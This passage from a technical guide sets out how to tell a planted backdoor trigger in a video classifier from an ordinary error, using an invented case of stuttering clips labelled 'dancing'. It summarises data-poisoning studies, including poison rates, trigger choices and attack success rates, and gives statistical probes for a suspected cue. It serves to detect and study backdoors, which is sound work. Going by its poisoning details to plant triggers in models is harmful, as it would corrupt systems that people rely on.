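Clean accuracy fell more here than in the experiments of Hammoud and colleagues. It dropped by more than five points in three of the twelve cases, and two variants of the trigger lowered Res(2+1)D's accuracy by 8.6 to 10.3 points. Even losses of that size are not specific evidence of a trigger, because training with a fifth of the labels wrong could lower accuracy by itself. These models were also weaker without a trigger. The clean SlowFast scored 84.5% on UCF-101, compared with 96.7% in the other study. With only one figure per model, it is hard to tell a real loss from chance variation between training runs.

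Li and colleagues, too, leave out the rate at which clean models send the altered clips to the target class.

### How many poisoned clips it takes

Li and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned clips on UCF-101. With 1% of the training data altered (at most about 130 clips), Res(2+1)D had an attack success rate of around 80%, while the other networks hardly learned the trigger. At 5%, both Res(2+1)D and SlowFast were above 90%. Li and colleagues found that Res(2+1)D learns the trigger before the normal task, and they consider it more susceptible than the others.

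The same poisoned clips can therefore produce a strong response in one network and almost none in another. If the service trains a different network on the contractor's clips and stutter no longer leads to "dancing", the clips may still be poisoned. Retraining the same design would be a better test.

Poisoning more clips can weaken the response to the trigger. In the clean-label experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the attack success rate was above 60% when 20% to 70% of the clips in the target class carried the patch, but it fell to almost zero when all of them did. They suspect that without clean examples the model learns little about the target class itself and relies on other features that stand out more than the patch.

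In the stuttering-clip case, if the 50 classes are equally large, fights make up 2% of the training set, and an employee who relabelled half of them would have poisoned 1% of it. Li and colleagues found that 1% was enough for only one of the networks they compared. Stutter is a coarser change than their trigger and may be easier to learn, but Hammoud and colleagues tested their glitches only at 10%. To reach that share, the employee would need clips from at least five of the service's classes. Hammoud and colleagues' figures of 97% and more are therefore weak evidence of what a few relabelled fights would do.

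### Traces in other kinds of video model

Since 2025, researchers have also planted triggers in models that outline objects, generate video or steer vehicles and robots. These models do not choose one label from a list, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of classifiers. But some of these studies include the comparison with a clean model.

*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) plants a trigger in a driving world model, which takes a few frames from a car's front camera and predicts the next ones. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames of some training sequences but not the next four, so that the rider vanished. They then counted how often the rider was missing from all four predicted frames. The rate was 18.8% for the clean model, 86.2% with 2.5% of the training sequences poisoned, and 92.5% with 5% poisoned.

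The clean model lost the rider in almost one case in five without being trained to. A single vanished rider is therefore only about five times as probable with the more heavily poisoned model as with the clean one. Ten sequences would distinguish the models much better, since the poisoned model would lose the rider in about nine and the clean model in about two. Poisoning did not worsen the predictions for sequences without the rider. The clearest trace of it was in the training data, where a rider repeatedly disappeared between one frame and the next. The study covers only one system and one trigger.

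In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) worked with models that outline an object after the user clicks on it or draws a box around it. Their trigger was meant to make the outline disappear. On one of their two data sets, the clean model returned an empty outline in 2.1% of triggered frames after a click. Four ordinary image-style triggers raised this rate only to between 3.4% and 4.0%.

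The researchers then trained the model in two stages, first to represent triggered frames differently from clean ones and then to return an empty outline for them. With a visible patch or a faint texture as the trigger, the rate rose to between 93% and 95%. Everyday objects such as a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball worked about as well. The model's attention also shifted to the patch, which did not happen after the failed attacks. But the two-stage method requires control over training, which a supplier of clips does not have.

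The failed attacks also lowered performance on clean video. On clean frames, the overlap between the predicted and true outlines (1 is perfect) was 0.642 for the clean model, 0.548 to 0.589 after the ordinary attacks, and 0.556 to 0.596 after the two-stage ones. The drop was about the same whether or not the trigger worked, so in this case it was a sign of altered training data rather than of a working backdoor.

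*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) found a similar variation in side effects with event cameras, which record when individual pixels get brighter or darker instead of taking whole frames. The attack shifts those times and leaves the labels correct. Clean accuracy stayed within two points of normal for recordings of handwritten digits but fell further for one model that classified hand gestures. The study also tested whether the timing changes alone made an unpoisoned model predict the target class, a check missing from the glitch experiments.

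*BadVideo* (2025) reports that one text-to-video model can hold several backdoors with different triggers, so finding one trigger does not rule out others. In *BadAction* (2026), another study of video generation, a pattern in the user's control inputs makes the generated video freeze and stop responding to further commands. The freeze there is an effect of the trigger, whereas in the stuttering-clip case it is the suspected trigger.

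### When a planted response is only partial

Some planted triggers succeed nearly 100% of the time, but several experiments found much lower rates, so a weak response does not rule out a planted trigger. In *AttackVLA* (2025), which covers models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, a visual trigger succeeded 46% of the time, a text trigger 67%, and the two together 58%.

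A second source of information can also weaken the response to a trigger. Hammoud and colleagues combined a video network poisoned with frame lag and a sound network trained on clean audio. The ASR was 63.4% when the networks scored the clip separately and the system merged their scores, but 98.2% when a single classifier used the features of both. Zhao and colleagues found a similar drop with optical flow, an estimate of how things move between frames. Their patch had an ASR of 68.5% on a network given only the frames, 15.2% on one given only the optical flow, and 54.7% when they averaged the two networks' outputs.

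If the service's classifier also uses the soundtrack, it might label only 60% of stuttering clips as "dancing" even though someone planted that response. An investigator should therefore find out what inputs the system uses before drawing conclusions from a moderate attack success rate.

### Common features and laboratory habits

In all three studies of video classifiers, a planted trigger makes the model assign clips from many classes to one class, while most clean clips keep their correct labels. Universal adversarial perturbations have the same effect on models without a planted trigger. Each poisoned training set also has a more specific feature, a batch of clips in which the cue appears with the target label. Where the attacker changed the labels, the new labels also contradict what the clips show. An archive of buffering live streams that nobody had tampered with could also pair buffering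 with one label, but it would not normally contain fights labelled "dancing".

Other regularities come from how researchers set up their experiments. The target is usually the first class on the list, and the attack is meant to move clips from every other class into it. Li and colleagues give practical reasons for attacking every class. Video models are hard to train, and an attack on only one or a few classes may not have enough poisoned clips to work. They add that a narrower attack would be more realistic in some settings, such as changing the meaning of a few signs in a sign-language translator. The contractor's employee would also care only about fights. If stutter turned fights into dances and left other clips alone, the attack would fit that motive but look unlike the published experiments.

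Researchers also typically use high poisoning rates and uniform triggers. They use the same trigger in training and testing, and often add it after the software has selected the frames, so that sampling cannot remove it. In one test, Li and colleagues added the trigger first and then discarded half of the frames, and the attack success rate for S3D was still 96.4%. Real stutter also varies in length and position, and separate tests are needed to show how a model responds to stutter that resembles the trigger but doesn't match it exactly.

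Researchers who study attacks have a reason to look for settings that work. Li and colleagues, for example, adjusted the image-style triggers they borrowed until the attacks were effective. The attack success rates (ASRs) in these studies therefore describe competent attacks under favourable conditions, and a saboteur who cannot test the finished model may do much worse. If an investigator used these studies to assume a 95% chance that a planted trigger produces a high ASR, that figure would probably be too high. The investigator would then treat a low ASR as stronger evidence against a planted trigger than it is.

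## Studies of ordinary errors in video classifiers

To judge whether an error cluster is suspicious, an investigator needs to know what unpoisoned models get wrong, and experiments with planted triggers mostly leave this out. Research on background bias and damaged video fills part of the gap, because the models in these studies were not deliberately given triggers and so provide examples of ordinary errors. However, most of the studies report overall accuracy, and only a few record which wrong classes the models assigned.

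### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

Many actions happen in particular places, so a model can often guess the action from the scene alone. In *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019) measured this scene bias in UCF-101. They trained a simple classifier on the output of an image network that had learned only to recognise scenes. It identified the correct action in 59.7% of clips, compared with 1.0% for random guessing. They define scene bias as the natural logarithm of the ratio between these two figures, which is 4.09 for UCF-101. A data set whose scenes didn't help predict the action would score zero. They describe Diving48, a set of clips showing 48 kinds of dive, as having no significant scene or object bias.

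This shows that the scenes contain the information, but not that video classifiers use it. To test whether they do, researchers cut the person out of one video and paste them onto the background of another. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky tried this in *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) on Slow-Only, a version of SlowFast without the Fast pathway. The network predicted the person's action for 11.7% of the clips and the action from the background video for 26.2%. Random guessing among the 400 classes would pick the background video's action 0.25% of the time.

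The remaining 62% of clips were assigned to neither class, perhaps partly because of the editing itself. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) used crowd workers to confirm that the actions in its own edited clips were still recognisable. Figures from different papers are also not always comparable. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) counts background errors as a share of wrong predictions only, and by that measure the 26.2% would be about 30%.

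Results for individual backgrounds vary widely around the average. Zhou and colleagues break them down for CLIP, an image model that matches pictures to text and was given only the middle frame of each clip. When the background came from "presenting weather forecast", CLIP assigned that label to 89.1% of the clips, whatever the person was doing. The figure was 75.4% for "decorating the christmas tree" and zero for "dancing ballet" and "playing clarinet". They found that the bias is strongest where a background is distinctive and nearly always accompanies the action.

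If the weather studio is the candidate cue, 89.1% is in effect an attack success rate (ASR) on an unpoisoned model, and it is higher than the 82.2% that Zhao and colleagues reached with their planted patch. The result comes from an image model and from the most extreme of 400 classes, so it is weak evidence of what is typical of video networks. But a high ASR alone does not prove that a trigger was planted, especially if the investigator picked the cue because it stood out.

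Shortcuts also help a model on ordinary clips. Zhou and colleagues trained Slow-Only on 50 classes, first with complete videos and then with the backgrounds removed. Removing the backgrounds cut background errors on the swapped clips from 23.4% to 2.1%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary clips from 49.9% to 23.5%. Adding training clips of people pasted onto random scenes instead cut background errors to 14.4% and lowered accuracy by about three points.

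A background is one kind of static information, meaning anything a single frame reveals. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) contrasts static information with dynamic information, which takes several frames to see. The paper's method compares videos with the same motion but different visual styles, and counts the internal units that respond to what the videos share. An extended version, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022), notes that the two kinds of information do not separate completely, because a moving object also reveals its outline.

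A simpler check is to play clips backwards. Schiappa and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy by only 3 to 6 percentage points for six networks on Kinetics-400, but by 30 to 49 points for four networks on Something-Something v2, where many actions turn into their opposites when reversed. The networks therefore needed little information about the direction of time to classify Kinetics clips.

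Newer models vary just as much. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) replaced every frame of a clip with one still and compared the model's internal representation before and after. The similarity, where 1 means no change in direction, was 0.86 for Google's VideoPrism and 0.34 for Meta's V-JEPA 2. A model like VideoPrism would probably respond less to stutter than to a logo.

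### Accuracy on damaged clips

Schiappa and colleagues applied each kind of damage at five levels of severity. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points, first on Kinetics-400 and then on Something-Something v2. X3D is a small 3D network built for efficiency.

| Damage | I3D | SlowFast | X3D | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 39 / 36 | 48 / 55 | 39 / 26 | 20 / 30 |
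| Motion blur | 22 / 21 | 27 / 26 | 26 / 14 | 20 / 15 |
| JPEG compression | 7 / 26 | 6 / 35 | 8 / 14 | 5 / 15 |
| MPEG-2 compression | 10 / 37 | 11 / 38 | 13 / 16 | 9 / 18 |
| Frozen frames | 3 / 35 | 4 / 32 | 4 / 21 | 1 / 14 |

Blur does similar harm on Kinetics and Something-Something, but frozen frames barely matter on Kinetics and do serious harm on Something-Something. Whether a classifier's strong sensitivity to frozen frames is surprising therefore depends on its classes. Frozen frames should have little effect on a classifier that separates swimming from cooking, but they may matter more for one that separates fights from dances, which may differ mainly in how people move.

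These results also put an upper limit on how often an unpoisoned model sends stuttering clips to one wrong class, a rate the glitch-trigger experiments did not measure. The published scores imply that the Kinetics networks still classified roughly 70% to 80% of frozen clips correctly, so at most about 30% can have gone to any single wrong class, and the real share was probably far smaller. By comparison, Hammoud and colleagues measured a rate of at least 97% after planting frame lag in I3D. On Something-Something, I3D classified only about 26% of frozen clips correctly, so the limit there is much weaker, at about 74%. Both limits are averages over the five levels of severity, and the rate under the heaviest freezing could exceed them.

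Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, tested eight networks on smaller versions of the same two data sets. Packet loss, a common fault in streamed video, lowered every network's accuracy by 6.5 to 7.6 points on the Kinetics clips and by 6.0 to 8.5 points on the Something-Something clips. A lower frame rate reduced accuracy by at most 1.9 points on Kinetics but by up to 11.9 on Something-Something. For some kinds of damage, the drop varied more between networks. Artificial rain on Something-Something clips lowered TimeSformer's accuracy by 8.3 points and that of TAM, a 2D network, by 42.6.

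One ordinary explanation for the stuttering-clip case is that the training set contained very few stuttering clips. Yi and colleagues' results suggest that adding some might not help much. In a test with 40 classes, a network trained on clean clips scored 78.9% on clean clips and 72.0% on clips with packet loss. Training the same design on clips with packet loss raised accuracy on such clips only to 73.0%. Training on clips with motion blur helped more, raising accuracy on blurred clips from 71.8% to 75.7%, but accuracy on clean clips fell to 71.3%.

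Recent models still lose accuracy on damaged clips. Alrasheed and colleagues imitated one long stutter by repeating the last visible frame over 12.5%, 37.5% or 62.5% of the clip. On kitchen videos in 106 classes, five models kept on average between 82% and 89% of their accuracy on clean clips. The model in *MATA* (2026) sees one example of each of five kinds of dive and then classifies new clips. It scored 80.1% on clean clips, 74.2% when frames were missing and 63.7% under Gaussian noise.

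Video-language models, which answer questions about a clip, show comparable losses. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *GRAPE-Bench* that 23 such models lost 7.8 to 11.4 points on damaged video. Missing or shuffled frames alone may matter less. In *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025), several models' scores changed by about 3 points or less, although Anthropic's Claude models did worse.

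*GRAPE-Bench* also reports that the model MiniCPM-V 4.5 did better than Cosmos-Reason2 on driving videos with artificial rain, but worse on footage of real rain. Stutter that an investigator adds with software may likewise differ from the stutter in real uploads.

### Which wrong class the damaged clips go to

When a classifier loses accuracy, its errors may be spread over many wrong classes or concentrated in one. Schiappa and colleagues examined this on Something-Something v2, using clips damaged at the second-highest level of severity, and found that the networks often predicted only a few classes for all the clips. SlowFast assigned many noisy clips to "Showing something next to something". When the damage affected timing, its most common wrong answer was "Hitting something with something", followed by "Stacking number of something". TimeSformer handled the timing damage much better but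 had similar trouble with noise.

This is the closest published parallel to the stuttering-clip case, because ordinary damage makes an unpoisoned network assign clips of many kinds to one wrong class. Schiappa and colleagues suggest this happens because out-of-order frames make objects seem to strike each other at random moments, which looks like hitting. Stutter could similarly make a fight look like dancing by breaking it into abrupt poses. They chart the concentration of predictions in one class but do not report the share of clips assigned to each class, so the attack success rate cannot be calculated from their results.

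Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, offer a more general explanation. Across eight data sets, including damaged still images, they observed that predictions often drift towards one constant answer as inputs become less like the training data. That answer is usually close to the best guess a model could make without seeing the input, which for an ordinary classifier means giving each class a probability equal to its share of the training set. A model that falls back on this guess would favour the most common class, with low confidence if the classes are about equal in size. This could explain the cluster if "dancing" is the largest of the service's 50 classes, but it fits badly if "dancing" is a small class and the model is confident.

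The evidence conflicts on whether different kinds of damage lead to the same wrong labels. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found similar patterns of confusion across 15 kinds of damage to small still images, in classifiers that adapt to the test data. But in SlowFast, noise and timing damage favoured different classes. The service can check its own model by adding noise, blur and compression to smooth clips. If these also produce "dancing", the model probably tends to give that label to poor video, and stutter needs no special explanation. If only stutter produces it, a planted trigger and a link between stutter and dancing that nobody planted both remain possible.

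### Look-alikes, rare groups, labels and accidental marks

Some classes are hard to tell apart even in perfect video. Something-Something v2 includes 22 classes of pretended or failed actions, such as pretending to pick something up, which differ from the real actions only in small details of contact. Alrasheed and colleagues found that two of them, failing to twist something and pretending to take something from somewhere, were among the three hardest for all four models they compared. Schiappa and colleagues mention an automatic camera at a football match that kept mistaking a linesman's bald head for the ball. The camera system tracked an object rather than classifying clips, but it made the same kind of error.

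Video classifiers can also make more errors on unusual versions of an action. Schiappa and colleagues collected 4,708 such clips for 47 of the UCF-101 classes, which vary in style, lighting, scenery and performers. The two networks they tested generally performed poorly on them. MViT, a transformer, did better when the scene changed or something blocked the view, while ResNet50 did better when the playback speed or the age of the performers changed.

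Reviewers can find label mistakes just by watching the clips. Careless labels in the training set can teach a model a wrong rule, as in the live-stream archive where everything is labeled "dancing". Wrong labels in the test set cause correct predictions to be counted as errors.

Watermarks, captions and channel logos can mislead a classifier in the same way as backgrounds. If one broadcaster supplied most of the clips in a class, its logo predicts the label. This may partly explain why weather forecasts misled CLIP, since they often carry captions and a logo. Swapping the whole background does not show which part of it mattered. A genuine logo also has the same shape and position in every clip, so uniformity is not evidence that someone planted a logo, although it would be suspicious in stutter.

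### Finding error clusters by software

A moderator notices only the obvious clusters of errors. Software can search for others by turning each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together, and then looking for groups with many errors.

*VISLIX* (2025), a tool for models that detect objects in still images, shows how to group errors. It builds an embedding for each detection from the object and its surroundings, then runs an algorithm that finds dense regions among the false and missed detections and discards isolated errors as noise. The tool then looks for correct detections near each group, so that a user can see how often the model fails there. This last step matters because errors also cluster wherever there are many examples. For instance, if 60% of misclassified clips stutter but so do 60% of all clips, stuttering is not associated with the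 errors.

What the software can find depends on the embedding. *Domino* (2022) uses embeddings that place different kinds of data, such as images and text, in one space. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) instead groups examples by the training data that most influenced the model's predictions on them, so errors that look unrelated can fall into one group because they have the same source. For video, the embedding has to cover time as well as appearance. If it comes from single frames, a stuttering clip looks the same as a smooth one, and the software will miss a cluster of errors on stuttering clips.

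Such searches also find groups whose high error rates are due to chance. Suppose the service sorts 4,000 clips into 200 groups of 20 similar clips, and its model gets 10% of clips wrong regardless of group. The average group contains two errors, but by chance about two of the 200 groups will contain six or more, at least three times the normal error rate. The clips in those groups will still have something in common because the software grouped them by similarity. Searching only among the errors, or trying several embeddings, makes such chance findings more likely.

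Testing new clips can reveal that a cluster of errors arose by chance. If the service collects 20 new clips that fit the description of one of those groups, it should again expect about two errors. The group's description also needs testing. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites research by Johnson and colleagues in which models did badly on the group that the software had found, but often not on a complete set of examples of the same concept. For example, 20 misclassified clips may all stutter even though the model classifies most other stuttering clips correctly.

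Developers usually test these methods on data into which they have built a weakness. *Domino*, for instance, creates a link of a chosen strength between the label and another attribute. Such tests show how well a method finds a weakness that is present. To learn the method's false alarm rate, an investigator would also have to run it on data with no weakness.

### Supposed signs of an ordinary error

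People sometimes judge an error to be ordinary if it sets in gradually, if the wrong class resembles the right one, or if independently trained models make the same mistake. Studies of ordinary errors give each of these ideas some support, but they include no poisoned models. They can show how often ordinary errors have a feature, but a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often errors caused by planted triggers have it.

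**Gradual onset.** Accuracy usually falls gradually as damage to the video gets worse. Alrasheed and colleagues found this for most kinds of damage in the two V-JEPA models they examined. The exception was elastic transform, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber. It reduced accuracy steeply, and at the highest severity it left every model with less than a tenth of its clean accuracy. A smooth average can hide sudden changes, since each clip may switch labels at a different point. An investigator should therefore increase the stutter in single clips and note where each label changes. An abrupt switch is weak evidence of a trigger until someone measures how often clean models also switch abruptly.

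**Resemblance between the classes.** When Alrasheed and colleagues played kitchen videos backwards, between 43% and 81% of the labels that changed switched to the opposite action, depending on the model. These errors make sense, since a reversed clip of someone opening a fridge does show a fridge closing. But ordinary errors can also look absurd. The noisy clips that SlowFast labelled "Showing something next to something" came from many different actions, and a person eating ice cream in front of a weather map resembles a forecaster only in the background. The classes must be similar in the features the model uses, which may not be the ones a person notices. An odd wrong class is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, and a plausible one is equally poor evidence against it, because a saboteur can choose a target class that looks like a natural mistake.

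Some ordinary errors occur across models. All four of Alrasheed and colleagues' models did poorly on the same two pretended actions, and packet loss harmed all eight of Yi and colleagues' networks about equally. Other errors depend on the model's design. For example, TAM performs much worse in rain, and SlowFast tends to label clips with damaged timing as "hitting." If a second network does not make the same mistake, that is therefore only weak evidence of a trigger, especially if the two networks differ in design.

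A failure shared by two models helps distinguish an ordinary error from a planted trigger only if the models were trained on different data. Two networks trained on the contractor's clips could both have learned from the same poisoned examples.

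## Testing a suspected cue by adding and removing it

An investigator can test whether stutter causes an error cluster by running a controlled probe, an experiment that changes the stutter and as little else as possible. Variations on the probe also give evidence, though much weaker, about where the response came from.

### The probe, step by step

1. Describe the cue exactly enough for software to reproduce it, for example "frames 15 and 16 of every 32 are copies of frame 14". Name the class that the errors seem to favour before running any tests.
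2. Take new clips from many classes, leaving out the suspected target class, and let a random number decide which of them receive the cue.
3. Give another random group of clips a harmless edit that changes the picture about as much.
4. Remove the cue from real clips that the model gets wrong.
5. For every clip, record whether the label is wrong and which label the model gave.

Because the stutter is added to clips at random, dark or shaky clips will be about equally common in both groups. Editing software usually recompresses clips when saving them, so the clips without the stutter should go through the same software. The investigator should add the stutter before the system selects its frames, as in a real upload, and check that the system did not skip all the repeated frames.

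For a two-frame freeze, the harmless edit could be a brightness change to the same two frames, adjusted to alter the pixels by the same average amount as the freeze does. If this causes as many errors, the model is sensitive to disturbance in general rather than to the freeze specifically.

It isn't always obvious which edits are harmless. Reese and colleagues added control patches to pictures of traffic signs and ran the pictures through image classifiers. Each patch was plain black, random noise, or an image of a sign the model had never learned. In the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size. On the sign itself, black patches caused more errors than the other two kinds, and even small ones sometimes caused errors, perhaps because they hid part of the sign. An investigator should therefore try more than one control edit.

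Removing stutter is harder than adding it, because the frames that the freeze replaced are gone. The investigator can ask the uploader for the original recording or use software to estimate the missing frames from their neighbours. Some failing clips are borderline cases that almost any edit would correct, so this step also needs a control, in which the software rebuilds the same number of frames in a smooth part of other failing clips. If removing the stutter corrects many more labels than the control does, the errors depended on the stutter. If it doesn't, but adding stutter to smooth clips still causes errors, the real clips probably contain another cause as well, such as compression damage.

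### The average causal effect and its z-score

Reese and colleagues give a formula for the effect that a probe like this measures. Let Y be the true class of an input and Z the feature under test. M is 1 if the model's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. For inputs of class y, the average causal effect of changing the feature from b to a is

ACE(b → a | y) = E[M | do(Z = a), Y = y] − E[M | do(Z = b), Y = y].

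E stands for the average, and do(Z = a) means setting the feature to a rather than selecting inputs that already have that value. Since M is 0 or 1, each average is an error rate. If the model mislabels 90% of fights with stutter added and 10% without it, the effect of stutter on the error rate for fights is 0.8. Holding the true class fixed keeps differences in difficulty between classes from looking like an effect of the feature.

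In practice the investigator has a limited number of inputs. If m of n inputs fail with the feature and m′ of n′ fail without it, the two error rates are p = m/n and p′ = m′/n′, and the error rate in both groups together is q = (m + m′)/(n + n′). The z-score is

z = (p − p′) / √( q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/n′) ).

The denominator is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. If the feature had no effect, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Reese and colleagues use z only when each group contains at least five errors and five correct answers, because the approximation is poor for smaller numbers.

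A high z-score makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't mean the effect is large. With 100,000 clips in each group, a rise in the error rate from 6% to 7% gives a z of about 9. An investigator should therefore report both error rates with the score.

### A demonstration on satellite images

Reese and colleagues tried the score on an image classifier that names the type of facility in a satellite photograph. They trained the classifier on Functional Map of the World, which has more than a million images from over 200 countries in about 60 classes, and it reached 67% accuracy. They then compared its error rates by map zone, month, hour of the day and cloud cover.

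For military facilities, the most extreme score for the hour of the day was −14.3, which compares photographs taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with those taken at any other time. Reese and colleagues interpret a similar score of −15.5, for a group of map zones, as fewer errors inside the group. If the −14.3 is read the same way, the model made fewer mistakes about military facilities in photographs from that hour. Reese and colleagues conclude that the time of day is a significant natural vulnerability for this class.

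That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The formula applies when someone sets the hour, but Reese and colleagues sorted existing photographs by hour. The two procedures give the same answer only if the hour is unrelated to anything else that affects the errors. They acknowledge that their independence assumption is strong, and it is doubtful for satellite images. Cloud cover depends on the month and the region, and photographs from a particular hour may come mostly from certain countries or satellites. If the bases photographed between 8:00 and 9:00 stand in open desert, the desert may explain why they are easy to recognise. Photographing the same bases at several hours would be a better test.

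Another problem is that −14.3 is the most extreme of 288 scores, one for each combination of 24 starting hours and 12 window lengths (1 to 12 hours). If the hour had no effect and the windows were independent, at least one score would fall beyond ±3 about 54% of the time. The windows overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a score of 3 would still be weak evidence. A simple correction for 288 tests raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.8. The reported score is far beyond that, so the search alone does not account for it, although it probably exaggerates the size of the effect. Choosing the window on half of the photographs and testing it on the other half would avoid that exaggeration.

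The score also counts only errors and ignores which wrong class the model chose. For a suspected trigger, that is half of the evidence.

### The stuttering clips

In the invented case, the service takes 400 smooth clips from the 49 classes other than dancing and adds stutter to 200 of them, chosen at random. Another 200 clips get the brightness edit. If the service only compared the error rates of stuttering and smooth uploads, it would repeat the satellite study's main mistake.

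| | Stutter added | No edit | Brightness edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong label | 184 | 12 | 14 |
| Labelled "dancing" | 160 | 2 | 2 |

The error rates with and without stutter are 92% and 6%, and the rate in both groups together is 196/400, or 49%. The z-score is therefore

z = (0.92 − 0.06) / √( 0.49 × 0.51 × (1/200 + 1/200) ) ≈ 17.2.

The stutter adds 86 percentage points to the error rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81 to 91 points. Chance would almost never produce such a difference. The brightness edit has hardly any effect, so not every change to two frames causes the errors. Because the service assigned the stutter at random, it can conclude that this kind of stutter does cause them.

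The z-score of 17.2 is very strong evidence that the stutter causes the errors, but it does not show how the model learned to respond this way. An employee could have taught it that stutter means dancing by relabelling stuttering fights, or the model could have learned this from an archive of buffering live streams. If both would be equally likely to produce 184 errors in one group and 12 in the other, the likelihood ratio between sabotage and accident is 1, and the result is not evidence for or against sabotage.

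The service could also test each clip twice, once with stutter and once without. The z-score above would then be wrong, because it assumes that the two groups contain unrelated clips. McNemar's test is the usual choice for paired results like these. It ignores the clips that the model gets right both times or wrong both times and uses only those where the result changes. If b clips fail only with stutter and c clips fail only without it, the statistic is

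(b − c)² / (b + c),

and its square root can be read like a z-score. Suppose that 200 clips give the same totals as before, 184 failures with stutter and 12 without, and that 10 clips fail both times. Then b is 174 and c is 2, the statistic is about 168, and its square root is about 13.

Pairing matters more when the effect is small and many clips are hard anyway. Suppose a faint logo raises failures from 60 to 72 out of 200 clips. If each condition uses different clips, z is 1.3. If the same 200 clips appear in both conditions, with 14 failing only with the logo and 2 failing only without it, the square root of McNemar's statistic is 3.

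### Which classes the errors come from and go to

To find out where the response comes from, the investigator can vary the probe and compare the results with those expected under each explanation, starting with the predicted class. In the invented case, 160 of the 184 errors, or 87%, are "dancing". Either a planted trigger with a single target class or the live-stream archive, which links stutter only to dancing, would produce this pattern. Even a model without such a link may favour one class when the timing is damaged, as SlowFast did with "Hitting something with something". Concentration on one class therefore rules out little except general confusion.

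Errors spread over several classes don't rule out a planted trigger either. In *T-Backdoor*, Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) used recordings from event cameras to plant timing triggers in spiking neural networks, which compute with brief pulses. Some triggers slowed the playback by repeating frames, much like stutter, and others delayed the whole recording by a fixed number of steps. In one experiment, they gave each trigger setting its own target class. With five delays, the average attack success rate was above 99% on all three data sets. With five playback speeds, it was 98%, 79% and 66%.

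Pooling the results for all the delays in that experiment would show errors going to five classes, which an investigator might mistake for ordinary confusion. The service should therefore record the predicted class separately for each length of freeze. If two-frame freezes led to "dancing" and three-frame freezes to "cooking", buffering would be a poor explanation, because real interruptions vary in length and that length is unlikely to depend on the action in an archive's videos.

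The service can also check which true classes are affected. In the published attacks on video classifiers, the trigger usually works on every class, including those that look nothing like the target. A link between stutter and dancing that nobody planted could also affect every class, but it would probably have more influence on recordings of people moving about than on a close-up of someone chopping onions. A planted trigger can also affect only some classes. Miah and colleagues describe a variant in which the attacker relabels triggered recordings from chosen classes and keeps the correct labels on triggered recordings from the others, so the model learns to ignore the trigger in those other classes.

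If adding stutter turns fights into "dancing" but hardly affects other clips, that would suit the contractor's employee. However, it may also happen because fights look more like dancing than the other clips do. To check, the service could add stutter to other clips that resemble dancing, such as gymnastics or martial arts displays. If only the labels on fights changed, resemblance would be a less likely explanation.

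### More frames and stronger cues

People may expect a planted trigger to work either fully or not at all, and errors from an ordinary weakness to increase with the amount of damage. An investigator can test this by increasing the number of frozen frames, or the strength of a blur, in the videos given to one trained model. Much published research instead tests which triggers an attacker can plant. Miah and colleagues, for example, trained a new model for each playback speed and found success rates near 100% for most speeds and 96% to 98% at 1.2 times normal speed. *BadAction*, the study of video generation, varied the length of its trigger from two to five user actions and found that a longer trigger was not always more effective. These results don't show how a single model responds to different amounts of the same cue.

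Hammoud and colleagues trained models on UCF-101 with triggers in 1, 8, 16 or all 32 frames of a clip, or in a random number of frames, then tested each model at doses of 1, 8, 16 and 32 altered frames. The trigger worked best across these tests in the model trained with a single altered frame. The shape of the dose curve therefore depends on how many frames the attacker altered in training. An attacker who trains with one altered frame can produce a response that is already strong at one frame and grows little as more frames are altered.

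A dose curve that starts high would be somewhat more typical of such an attack than of ordinary damage, which usually does more harm as it gets worse. But if the live-stream archive contained many very short freezes, a model trained on it could also respond strongly to one or two frozen frames. Hammoud and colleagues did not test a clean model in the same way, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio from their experiment.

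Shuai and colleagues included a clean model when they tested partial exposure to a trigger, a yellow rider. In their main test, the rider appeared in all four of the driving model's input frames. In a looser test, it could be missing from some of them.

| Training sequences poisoned | Rider lost, all four frames | Rider lost, looser test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 11.3% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 77.6% |
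| 5% | 92.5% | 78.4% |

Shuai and colleagues infer that the backdoor responds best to a trigger that persists over time. But the clean model's rate also fell, by 7.5 points compared with 14.1 for the more heavily poisoned model, so part of the decline may have nothing to do with poisoning. In relative terms, the difference between the two models was larger in the looser test, where the poisoned model lost the rider about seven times as often as the clean one, compared with five times in the main test.

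The looser test also mixes different amounts of exposure to the rider, so it gives only two rough points for how the success rate changes with exposure. Shuai and colleagues also built sequences with the rider in only the last two of the four frames, but they don't report a separate success rate for these.

### Near misses

An investigator can also test cues that are similar but not identical to the suspected one, such as a three-frame freeze instead of a two-frame freeze. In two experiments, such near misses still affected classifiers with planted triggers.

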